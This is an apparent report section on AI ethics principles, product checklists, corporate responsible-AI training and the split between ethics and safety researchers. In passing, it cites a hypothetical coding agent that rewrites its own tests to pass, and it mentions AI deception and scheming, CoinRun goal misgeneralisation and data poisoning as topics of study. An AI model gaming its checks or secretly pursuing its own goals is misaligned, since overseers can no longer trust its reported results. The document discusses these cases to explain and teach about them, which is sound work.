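In the handbook, value alignment means designing AI around the norms and values of the people who will use it. IBM illustrates its advice with a voice assistant for hotel rooms. The team expects guests to worry about a device that always listens for its wake word, so it makes clear that the assistant does not monitor them or keep the recordings. Because the hotels are in many countries, the team also consults linguists to make sure the assistant speaks the guests' languages and respects local customs.

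This is user research, and it addresses part of the alignment problem, because developers who do not know what guests want cannot write a good objective. But IBM gave no advice on checking whether a trained system had adopted the objective, which the CoinRun agents had not done. Its later list of pillars has explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy, but not value alignment.

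### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest list can be used to check whether the old pattern still holds. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The table summarises the ten headings and compares them with earlier lists. The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) gives the headings in full.

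| Dumfries House heading, summarised | Nearest earlier category |
|---|---|
| AI drives human progress | Beneficence |
| Prudence at the frontier | Asilomar's longer-term principles |
| AI serves people and the environment | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Power should not be unaccountable | Accountability |
| Human accountability where stakes are ultimate | Accountability; human oversight |
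| The principles cover the physical world too | None |
| Safe, honest and transparent by design | Safety; transparency |
| Fair sharing of benefits and burdens | Justice |
| Fulfilling work | Asilomar's shared prosperity, in part |
| Better access to education | Justice, in part |

Most of the headings have clear precedents, as do some of the details. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes one of the principles' "practical implications" as a right to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. The European expert group had asked for a right of appeal in its 2018 draft, which also contains a precedent for the special protection for children and vulnerable adults.

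None of the ten headings mentions privacy or discrimination, the subjects that Hagendorff had found most often. "Fair" now refers to who gains and who bears the burdens, rather than to whether a product works equally well for different groups. Concerns that the European group had put in a footnote are now much more prominent. "Prudence at the frontier" is the second heading, and the guidelines call on developers to address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Honesty was not a heading on Microsoft's, Google's or the EU's list. If it applies to what AI systems tell people, it is closer to alignment research than anything on those lists, though a heading cannot show how to test for it.

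The principles are weaker on human control than some reports suggest. The heading requires human *accountability*, whereas ABC News wrote that humans must always be in control of the technology. As with Microsoft's change of wording in 2018, the difference matters because somebody can be accountable for a system that nobody can stop. Hassabis went further in his own remarks, warning against building AI as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity that we risk ceding control to". In 2019, two members of the European group had threatened to leave over a passage on such possibilities.

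The criticism of voluntary principles has also returned. Ditchley wrote that it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation, and it describes the companies as participants, not signatories. Thesis9 points out that no body checks whether the companies comply, but adds that campaigners and regulators can now quote the text against a company that ignores it. In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Hassabis praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. Metzinger would probably have seen this as the kind of ethical debate he had complained about.

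Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2015 research agenda, welcomed the principles but said companies could not keep acting as if they alone decide what happens. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the reception for the principles at Buckingham Palace. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate an international agreement on AI, and has warned that waiting until the November 2027 summit would be too slow.

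## The AI fairness checklist and other checklists for product teams

ALTAI, the European expert group's list of questions for developers, was one of many AI checklists that organisations published around 2020. Pilots and surgeons had used checklists long before, and researchers in both fields have learned a good deal about when checklists work. Evidence about checklists for AI products is much more limited and comes mostly from interviews with the people who would have to fill them in.

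### Eight hospitals, and then Ontario

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. According to a summary of the study on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site about patient safety, an operating team goes through the list before the anaesthetic, immediately before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before they introduced the checklist and for 3,955 afterwards.

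| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complications in hospital | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The fall in deaths is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). But the study had no comparison group, so the hospitals might have been improving anyway, or staff might have taken more care because researchers were counting.

Ontario's push for all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists tested them under more ordinary conditions. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Before adoption, 0.71% of patients died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The death rate did not change significantly after adoption, and complications did not fall significantly.

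Ontario may have had less to gain because its death rate without the checklist was already below the rate that the eight hospitals achieved with it, although the two groups of patients were not directly comparable. Some staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that hospitals had followed the checklist as faithfully as they reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

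Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while deaths and infections after other kinds of surgery did not change significantly. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a heart hospital's own checklist to fewer deaths over time and stresses that teams have to complete it. Completion plausibly matters, but teams that complete their checklists are probably careful in other ways too.

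Aviation, which has used checklists since the 1930s, had learned a similar lesson. Madaio and colleagues recount that several airline crashes in the 1980s involved misused checklists. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks or ran several items together.

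### What a checklist item needs

Surgical teams know not to leave a sponge inside a patient, but under stress they sometimes do. A sponge count is a good checklist item for four reasons. The failure is familiar, there is an obvious moment to check for it (before the patient leaves the room), and one person, usually a nurse, does the counting. The team can also tell whether the item is complete, because the number of sponges taken out should equal the number put in.

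An item that lacks one of these conditions is easier to skip or fake. A busy team will put off an item that has no fixed moment, and if the item belongs to nobody, each person can assume that someone else has done it. The fourth condition is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, because a hospital's completed form does not prove that anyone looked for the sponge.

Some useful checklist items call for a discussion instead of checking for a known failure. Madaio and colleagues point to structural engineering, where a checklist may record that the right people have met and discussed a building's risks, including risks that nobody listed in advance. Surgical checklists partly work this way too. After hospitals introduced them, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen. However, it is easier to verify that a meeting took place than to judge its quality,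 and researchers have mostly studied engineering checklists in simulations.

### From oaths to Deon

In 2018, people were proposing an oath for data scientists like the one for doctors. Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil adapted the surgical checklist for data science in O'Reilly's *Of Oaths and Checklists*. They objected that people can take an oath once and never think of it again, that an oath doesn't tell anyone how to obtain informed consent from millions of users, and that it could even give cover to people doing unethical work.

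They preferred a checklist that a team would go over at the start of a project and complete before every release. Their inspiration was *The Checklist Manifesto* by the surgeon Atul Gawande, the senior researcher on the eight-hospital study. They wrote that checklists could eliminate basic surgical mistakes almost completely, which was too optimistic given the Ontario results from four years earlier.

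Five of their 13 questions are about fairness or bias and three are about consent. The others cover abuse of the technology, the diversity of the team, data security, redress for people it harms, and shutting it down. Two examples are:

- "Have we tested for disparate error rates among different user groups?"
- "Can we shut down this software in production if it is behaving badly?"

They wanted simple questions because these are harder to evade. The British government's Data Ethics Workbook had 46 questions, many of them open-ended, and they thought that having to answer so many would likely keep developers from thinking about ethics. They admitted that a team could tick a box after an inadequate analysis, but the team would at least be on record as claiming to have done the analysis.

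The data science company DrivenData soon turned the idea into Deon, a command-line program that adds an ethics checklist to a project. Its documentation, quoted in Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018), credits the article as a major influence and encourages teams to remove items that do not apply. The current version, in DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world*, has 21 items in five stages: data collection, storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. DrivenData pairs the items with real cases, including some where people handled the problem well.

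Deon has one item on a topic close to reward hacking. Under "metric selection", a team has to say whether it has considered the effects of optimising for its chosen metrics and looked at additional ones. This table compares that item and the two from the 2018 article with the sponge count.

| Item | Failure | Moment | Who | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the sponges | Sponge left in patient | Before the patient leaves the room | Usually a nurse | The numbers match |
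| Test error rates by group | Product works badly for some people | Start of project and every release | Unspecified | A test, once the team picks the groups and an acceptable gap |
| Be able to shut the software down | Software behaves badly | Start of project and every release | Unspecified | A trial shutdown |
| Consider the effects of the chosen metrics | System does well on the metric but not at its purpose | Modelling stage | Unspecified | No clear test |

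None of the three software items names an owner, since the questions all address "we". The metrics item also lacks a clear test of whether a team has satisfied it. The developers of a coding agent could honestly report that they had considered its metrics, then release an agent that rewrites its own tests. An item on deception by an AI system would have a similar problem.

Even the error-rate question is somewhat imprecise. The Microsoft team that built the gender classifier tested in *Gender Shades* could have completed this item by comparing men with women, and then lighter with darker skin, without noticing how badly the product served darker-skinned women. The preamble to Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist* warns that examining each group separately can hide such harms.

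### How Madaio and colleagues built their checklist

Madaio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, observed that few AI ethics checklists had been designed with the people expected to use them. To design theirs, they recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. More than half were product managers or data scientists.

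The work began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers showed participants a surgical checklist but no fairness checklist, so that participants would describe what they needed from a fairness checklist before seeing one. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and other Microsoft staff wrote a first draft of the fairness checklist, based on existing checklists and earlier research. It had six to fourteen items for each of six stages of a product's life.

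In the first round of workshops, 19 participants went through the draft. They used sticky notes to suggest changes, additions and removals, and coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or difficult for their team. The researchers revised the draft and drew storyboards showing how a company might use it well or badly. In the second round, 21 participants commented on the new draft and the storyboards, then sketched their own ideal version. The researchers then revised the checklist again.

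One result was a set of "pause points", a term from medicine for moments when people already stop and can fit in a check. The final checklist suggests some for each stage. For example, a team might consider a system's purpose at the meeting where managers approve the product, and assess its fairness at the review before launch. These pause points specify when to use the items more precisely than Deon's broad stages do.

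Madaio and colleagues kept some items that participants found hard. Most participants thought it would be difficult to consult people from the groups a system affects, because they lacked the resources or the methods. The researchers still included consultation in the early stages and the later tests, with a prompt to find out whether any group would prefer that the system did not exist. They also kept items on monitoring fairness after release, although participants whose teams tracked speed and revenue said they had no similar process for fairness.

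The checklist touches on alignment when a team defines its objective function. The team has to consider whether the assumptions behind the function are well justified, which could reveal a poor proxy. But in the next item, the team examines these choices for fairness-related harms. No item covers whether the trained system has adopted the objective.

### Social costs and box-ticking

Practitioners mostly wanted the checklist for social reasons. Fairness work in their companies depended on enthusiasts happening to notice a problem, sometimes because two of them sat near each other. Raising a problem could make a person unpopular. One participant complained that there was no set point for speaking up and felt like "this annoying squeaky wheel". Others worried about their careers, and one recalled senior staff telling a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing without worrying about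 the consequences.

Participants hoped an official step in the process would change this, because a person who raised a concern would only be doing what the process required. They had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled people. One participant said teams at first released products despite accessibility problems, but later delayed releases until they had fixed them. Official work also gets time and money. When a team has too much to do, another participant said, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes."

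Participants wanted to adapt the checklist to their products and to see worked examples, because a blank template left them unsure what a good answer looked like. They also wanted support from senior management. Some suggested including fairness in the performance measures companies use to judge product managers, perhaps as a quarterly report with red, yellow and green ratings.

Several people feared that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance. One remembered people completing security checklists and then assuming they were safe, "and they were not good". Another thought that any item requiring a certain number of things would be easy to game without making a product fairer. Such gaming is essentially reward hacking by people, since a manager whose bonus depends on a green rating has a reason to get it with as little work as possible.

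Madaio and colleagues responded by leaving out thresholds and using words such as "scrutinize" to prompt discussion. Teams can't game these items as easily, but they are also less likely to fail them. Microsoft's 2022 Standard was a compromise in which teams set their own targets but had to write them down, and a reviewer could object if a target was too easy.

The study's sample was probably skewed toward people who already cared about fairness, because the researchers recruited mainly through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Most participants were also predicting how they would use a checklist rather than describing how they had used one. Madaio and colleagues planned to try out their checklist with product teams next.

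### Toolkits, volunteers and missing owners

In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations. Three of the practitioners had used the fairness checklist, and another had used Deon. The main difficulty was unclear responsibility. Participants expected product managers to adapt the checklist, but did not know who should judge whether an item was complete or who could stop a product that did badly on an item. Some wanted an adviser with the authority to approve the answers, while others feared that this would turn the checklist into "busywork".

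It was also hard to turn the prompts into tasks. One participant loved the item about who gains and who loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Madaio and colleagues also doubted that teams building on large pretrained models could follow the six stages, because others had already done much of the earlier work. By 2026, many products are built on such models.

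Checklists are only a small part of what companies offer their engineers. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) found 57 AI ethics toolkits in 2021 and analysed 27, including 16 from technology companies. They classed only two as checklists, while 11 included open-source code. Many of the toolkits' writers acknowledged that fairness is a social problem as well as a technical one, but mainly gave engineers and data scientists technical work. Some told teams to consult affected communities without explaining how to find them or what to do if they objected.

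Wong and colleagues were particularly critical of the toolkits' assumptions about power. Deon's documentation describes developers as having "influence over how data science gets done", which may not be true of a junior employee facing a deadline. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources for employees who want to organise at work. Wong and colleagues read the toolkits rather than watching people use them, so a good team may well do better than its toolkit's instructions.

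However, interviews with people inside companies suggest that the criticism is fair. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Their companies usually acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, which had investigated the COMPAS risk scores, found out about a product.

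Most of the 26 also said they had no good way to measure the effect of their work, which made it hard to win credit or resources. Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop, where one recommendation was to give people at several levels of a company veto power. That would directly address the problem of ownership, because without a veto the company can still release a product that a checklist has shown to be unfair.

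### Whether checklists change products

None of these four studies compared products made with a checklist to products made without one. A comparison like Ontario's would need an outcome that many products share, such as the gap in error rates between groups of users, measured before and after companies adopt a checklist. A count of reviews, such as Microsoft's for sensitive uses, is closer to the hospitals' compliance figures than to such an outcome. The measured improvement in Microsoft's gender classifier came after outsiders published its error rates.

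The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. Michael Madaio co-wrote three of the four, and all four rely on small samples that the researchers chose for variety or reached through contacts. But the interviewees agree on the main obstacles, and they had little reason to make their employers look disorganised.

There is still a good case for checklists. They cost little compared with a product that fails in public, and they are well suited to catching known failures that people forget to test for. A team that has never compared error rates between groups will learn something the first time it does. Unlike a principle, a written answer also gives a reviewer or an auditor something to challenge later.

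Checklists can also improve a team's discussions, as they did for nurses and surgeons. The participant in the 2024 study who had used Deon held a meeting about the checklist at the start of each project. When someone later questioned why a model included race or gender, the team could point to that meeting, where it had agreed that it needed the data to measure unequal effects. But the same person said a checklist helps only people who take part in good faith, and did not know how to get a whole company to do so. Another participant thought the real benefit was that people who had filled in the form a few times began to notice the problems themselves, and that the completed form hardly mattered.

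## Company training courses in responsible AI

Companies also offer short online courses meant to teach staff, customers and the public to notice problems with AI. The alignment field's own introductory courses last for weeks and prepare people for a different kind of work.

### Three company courses

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, was one of the first companies to offer training in responsible AI. In May 2019, the industry analyst Shimmin reported in *Salesforce.com Asks AI-Curious Customers to First Invest in an Ethical Groundwork* that the company had added a module on the subject to Trailhead, its free learning site. By then, an administrator with no AI expertise could build a predictive model on Salesforce's platform in a few clicks. Shimmin thought such self-service tools exposed companies to legal trouble if their staff did not know how to guard against bias.

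Google's introductory course existed by September 2023, when the learning site Udacity last updated its version. Microsoft was offering its module on principles and practices by 2024.

| | Salesforce | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Responsible Creation of Artificial Intelligence | Introduction to Responsible AI | Embrace responsible AI principles and practices |
| Audience | Developers, designers, researchers, writers, product managers | General public | Business owners and business users |
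| Length | About 45 minutes | 30 minutes | Several short units |
| Topics | Ethical use of technology; what AI is; recognising bias; removing exclusion from data and algorithms | What responsible AI is; why it matters; how Google puts it into practice; Google's principles | Implications of AI; the six principles; setting up and running AI governance; Microsoft's own approach |
| Assessment or reward | 400 Trailhead points | A badge, or one assignment in the Coursera version | Neighbouring modules end with a short quiz |

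Learners can easily pass the quizzes without judging a case. Microsoft's *Knowledge check*, from a related module, has three multiple-choice questions, one of which asks for the primary purpose of the company's Responsible AI Standard. A newer Microsoft course on Coursera, updated in July 2026, is much more demanding. It takes about seven hours and has nine modules and 20 assignments graded by an AI system. The first module covers Microsoft's six principles and teaches learners to score a proposed use of AI against them.

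### The principles as a syllabus

Microsoft's older module follows the principles just as closely. Its unit *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* goes through all six in order and gives advice on each. Under inclusiveness, for example, it recommends that learners have people with disabilities test their systems.

Google's *Introduction to Responsible AI* also starts from the company's list, and its first objective is to understand why Google has principles. According to its current description, the course introduces three principles, down from seven in an older version from Google Cloud. The Coursera description of the Google Cloud version still listed the number as seven in April 2026, more than a year after Google had replaced those principles.

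Salesforce originally organised its module around bias. The launch announcement, *Beyond the Algorithm*, called understanding bias the first step in building responsible AI. Salesforce later added *Create Responsible Generative AI*, a unit in which learners have to list the company's five principles for developing responsible generative AI.

Microsoft and Google both encourage learners to develop an approach for their own organisations. The common categories probably spread partly in this way, since a manager who has just learned six principles is likely to start from those six.

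Microsoft's unit touches on alignment under reliability and safety. It explains that a system's reliability largely depends on the "range of situations and circumstances that developers anticipate during design and testing." The CoinRun failure is an example, because the designers of the training levels had always put the coin in the same place. The unit also recommends testing that systems "don't evolve in unexpected ways" and deciding when a system should ask for human input and hand over control. It does not discuss systems that fail to ask for human input because they have learned the wrong goal.

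In the unit, Microsoft also says that people have a duty to be honest and forthcoming about when, why and how they use AI, but it does not list honesty among the things to expect from the system.

Microsoft's *Prepare for responsible AI*, a 2026 version of the module's opening unit, fits the same pattern. Its examples are the Tay chatbot, deepfakes, a lending model that learns from biased past decisions, and risky uses such as facial recognition. In these cases, people abuse the technology, the data reflects past prejudices, or the use itself threatens someone's rights.

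### How many employees take the courses

All Microsoft employees must take Trust Code, a general business ethics course that includes training on responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), 99% had completed it by 22 January 2025. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training* gives the same percentage from the company's first report, in 2024.

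Attendance is lower when the training is optional. In 2024, seven learning sessions on responsible AI had 6,798 attendees in total, though people who came to several were presumably counted each time. Another 1,020 people attended a live event with 22 sessions.

The more specialised training has begun to cover subjects closer to alignment. In the year to June 2026, more than 3,000 engineers attended internal workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which means working out in advance how an agent could go wrong or how someone could attack it. Microsoft has made this method part of its Responsible AI Standard. These workshops probably matter more for agent safety than the 99% figure, because the attendees build the products.

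### The AI literacy duty in Article 4

Since 2 February 2025, such courses have also served as a way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The duty also covered contractors and others who operated AI systems for them. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

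The original wording did not strictly require a course, but the European Commission's 2025 *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the duty from companies and requiring only that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a softer duty. The final text kept Parliament's wording almost unchanged, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it came into force on 27 July.

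Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The duty is therefore weaker but still binding. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies do not need standardised training, an outside certificate or an AI officer. They should still consider the systems they use, the risks in the setting where they use them and what their staff already know. The regulator also recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

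A company that sends all its staff on Google's half-hour course and keeps their badges on file would have some evidence of training to show the regulator. Its case that the training was adequate would be weaker if staff were using AI to screen job applicants, because a general introduction would not teach them how the screening system fails.

Article 4 does not specify which risks a course should cover. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), by the policy organisation Interface, suggests that everyone should learn about fabricated outputs, bias, data exposure and privacy, and that people who oversee high-risk systems should also learn to recognise malfunctions and know when to override the system. A course on deceptive AI would also fit the legal definition, but the article does not require companies to offer one.

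### BlueDot Impact's courses

The best-known courses in the alignment field began as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and David Krueger of Cambridge University helped create the courses, according to the podcast host Soroush, who had taken one. The team that ran the early rounds founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to focus on teaching.

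The alignment course that began in February 2023 had eight weeks of reading and small online discussion groups, followed by a four-week project. The reading and discussion took about four hours a week, which adds up to more than 60 times the length of Google's course. Participants had to apply, and they were asked to evaluate and debate the arguments for worrying about advanced AI.

By 2025 BlueDot had a six-week course called Technical AI Safety. One participant's summary, *Technical AI Safety*, includes these topics:

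- methods for training safer models, such as filtering the training data and learning from human feedback, and the limits of those methods;
- evaluations, including how to measure a model's worst behaviour and how outside organisations test models;
- deception and scheming, meaning that a model secretly works towards goals of its own.

In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, another participant, a software engineer, describes a unit on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. BlueDot Impact's separate *AGI Strategy* course covers how soon AGI might arrive, the catastrophic harm it could do, and the incentives of companies and governments. Its recent participants include teachers, lawyers and community organisers as well as engineers.

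BlueDot openly uses its courses to recruit people into AI safety. It describes AGI Strategy as a "launchpad for your AI safety career", and people who finish the technical course can apply to work on a research project with an expert. Company courses, by contrast, assume that learners will stay in their current jobs.

BlueDot Impact says in a general description of itself that it has trained over 5,000 professionals since 2022, while its AGI Strategy page claims more than 10,000 alumni. The larger number may be more recent or based on a different way of counting. Microsoft's compulsory course reaches far more people than either figure, though most of them spend much less time on the subject.

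### What each side teaches

The table compares the topics in the Microsoft, Google and Salesforce courses with those in BlueDot's course descriptions and the two participants' accounts.

| Topic | Company courses | BlueDot courses |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unequal treatment | Microsoft, Salesforce | Not listed |
| Privacy and accessibility | Microsoft | Not listed |
| AI governance inside an organisation | Microsoft, Google | Not listed |
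| Harmful training data | Microsoft, Salesforce | Technical AI Safety |
| Testing a system's behaviour | Microsoft | Technical AI Safety |
| Understanding how a model reaches its outputs | Microsoft | Technical AI Safety |
| Deception and scheming | Not listed | Technical AI Safety |
| The arrival of AGI and catastrophic risks | Not listed | AGI Strategy |

The shared topics are less similar than the table suggests. Salesforce teaches people to find bias in training data, while BlueDot's participants studied how a small amount of deliberately poisoned data can affect even a very large model. Microsoft also lists malicious data among the things developers should prepare for.

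Microsoft advises checking that a system behaves as intended "based on established performance measures". Participants in BlueDot's course learn why such measures may be insufficient. A coding agent that rewrites its own tests would score well on such measures, so a developer who had taken only Microsoft's course might not notice the problem.

To make models understandable, Microsoft recommends choosing simpler ones and producing explanations that people can follow. This advice suits a bank that has to tell a customer why it refused a loan. Interpretability researchers usually have to work with a large existing model, and they look inside it partly because its own explanations may be false.

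Neither kind of course would fully prepare someone to run an AI product. A graduate of BlueDot's technical course might know how to look for scheming but have no practice comparing error rates between groups of customers.

### Whether training changes conduct

Course completion figures do not measure whether people act differently afterwards. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on a closely related question. The ACM, a professional association for computing, had just updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

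Participants imagined that they had joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

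Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected when inspectors were testing a car and cut its pollution only then. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

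The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. Reading a code also differs from taking a course, although Google's half-hour introduction is arguably closer to reading a code. Earlier experiments in other professions had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

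Knowing about a real case may have had more effect. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate when the researchers asked about news stories would have written the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013). The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics. But the result supports teaching with cases, as Microsoft does with Tay. Dieselgate would also be a good case for a lesson on deceptive alignment, because the cars fully limited their emissions only during tests, although in that case engineers planned the deception.

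There is little evidence on the newer AI courses. Interface wrote in August 2026 that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. Part of the difficulty is measuring what people learn. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that researchers had designed the validated tests of AI literacy for students and the general public, not for particular jobs. Interface therefore advises against introducing certificates until there is a reliable way to measure learning.

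BlueDot has alumni at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The software engineer who took the technical course also wrote that the interpretability unit had changed what they were working on. These are larger changes in conduct than a company course aims for. But people who apply for a course on AI safety are already more likely than most to look for work in the field, so a fair test would have to compare those who took the course with similar applicants who did not get a place.

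## How the ethics and alignment communities grew apart

The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability and social harm, while the AI safety community studies alignment and the severe risks that capable AI systems could pose. They had always been separate groups with some shared members, but in May 2017 the Partnership on AI welcomed Data & Society and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in the same announcement. A series of events from 2018 onwards made cooperation harder, and by 2023 researchers from the two sides were criticising each other in open letters and in the press.

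### Separate venues and funders

In 2018 a full conference, now called FAccT, replaced the FAT/ML workshops, and two professional societies started AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. These became the ethics community's main venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that safety researchers have never had their own peer-reviewed conference. They publish at general machine learning conferences, and much of their newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. A lawyer or sociologist might therefore review a paper on biased hiring software, while the first critics of a post on deceptive alignment would usually already take the idea seriously.

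The two communities also had different funders. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, became the largest charitable funder of safety research. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists hold some version of longtermism, which gives people in the far future as much moral weight as people alive today. Ethics researchers relied more on universities, technology companies and older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Later the safety community set up its own introductory courses, so newcomers to the two communities also started out separately.

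### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's ethical AI team. Managers objected to a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others, and asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set out conditions for staying. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru maintained that she had not resigned. Fortune (2023) writes that Google fired her, partly because of the paper. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, whom the published paper credits as "S. Shmitchell".

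*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared at FAccT in March 2021 and made three main objections to building ever larger language models. First, training them uses a great deal of energy. Second, text from the web overrepresents some people's views and contains abuse, and the datasets are too big for anyone to document properly. Third, a language model produces likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning, as a parrot might, but readers tend to assume that someone meant something by them.

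The third objection all but rules out deceptive alignment. If a chatbot means nothing by its words, it cannot be hiding a plan, and talk of its goals only draws attention away from the company that built it. The dismissals seemed to confirm that the company was the real problem. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a lasting grievance among ethics researchers. Some had suffered professionally for raising concerns about algorithmic harm, often at companies that later invested heavily in the alignment community's concerns, or at least professed to share them.

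A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) so that researchers could do such work outside the large companies.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The dispute reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter now has more than 31,000 signatures. Some early ones were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping, and the institute began to verify new signatories, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

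The letter borrowed from both communities. It raised the prospect that machines would flood the public with propaganda and take away fulfilling jobs, and that people would lose control of civilisation. It asked for auditing, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. To support the claim that AI poses profound risks, the institute listed a dozen works, starting with "Stochastic Parrots" and including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper from AIES.

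On 31 March that paper's four listed authors replied. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they described the institute as longtermist and warned against distraction by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They wrote that responsibility lies with the builders of AI systems, not with the systems. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

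Mitchell also told reporters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She thought the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's largest listed donor for 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about $4.2 million.

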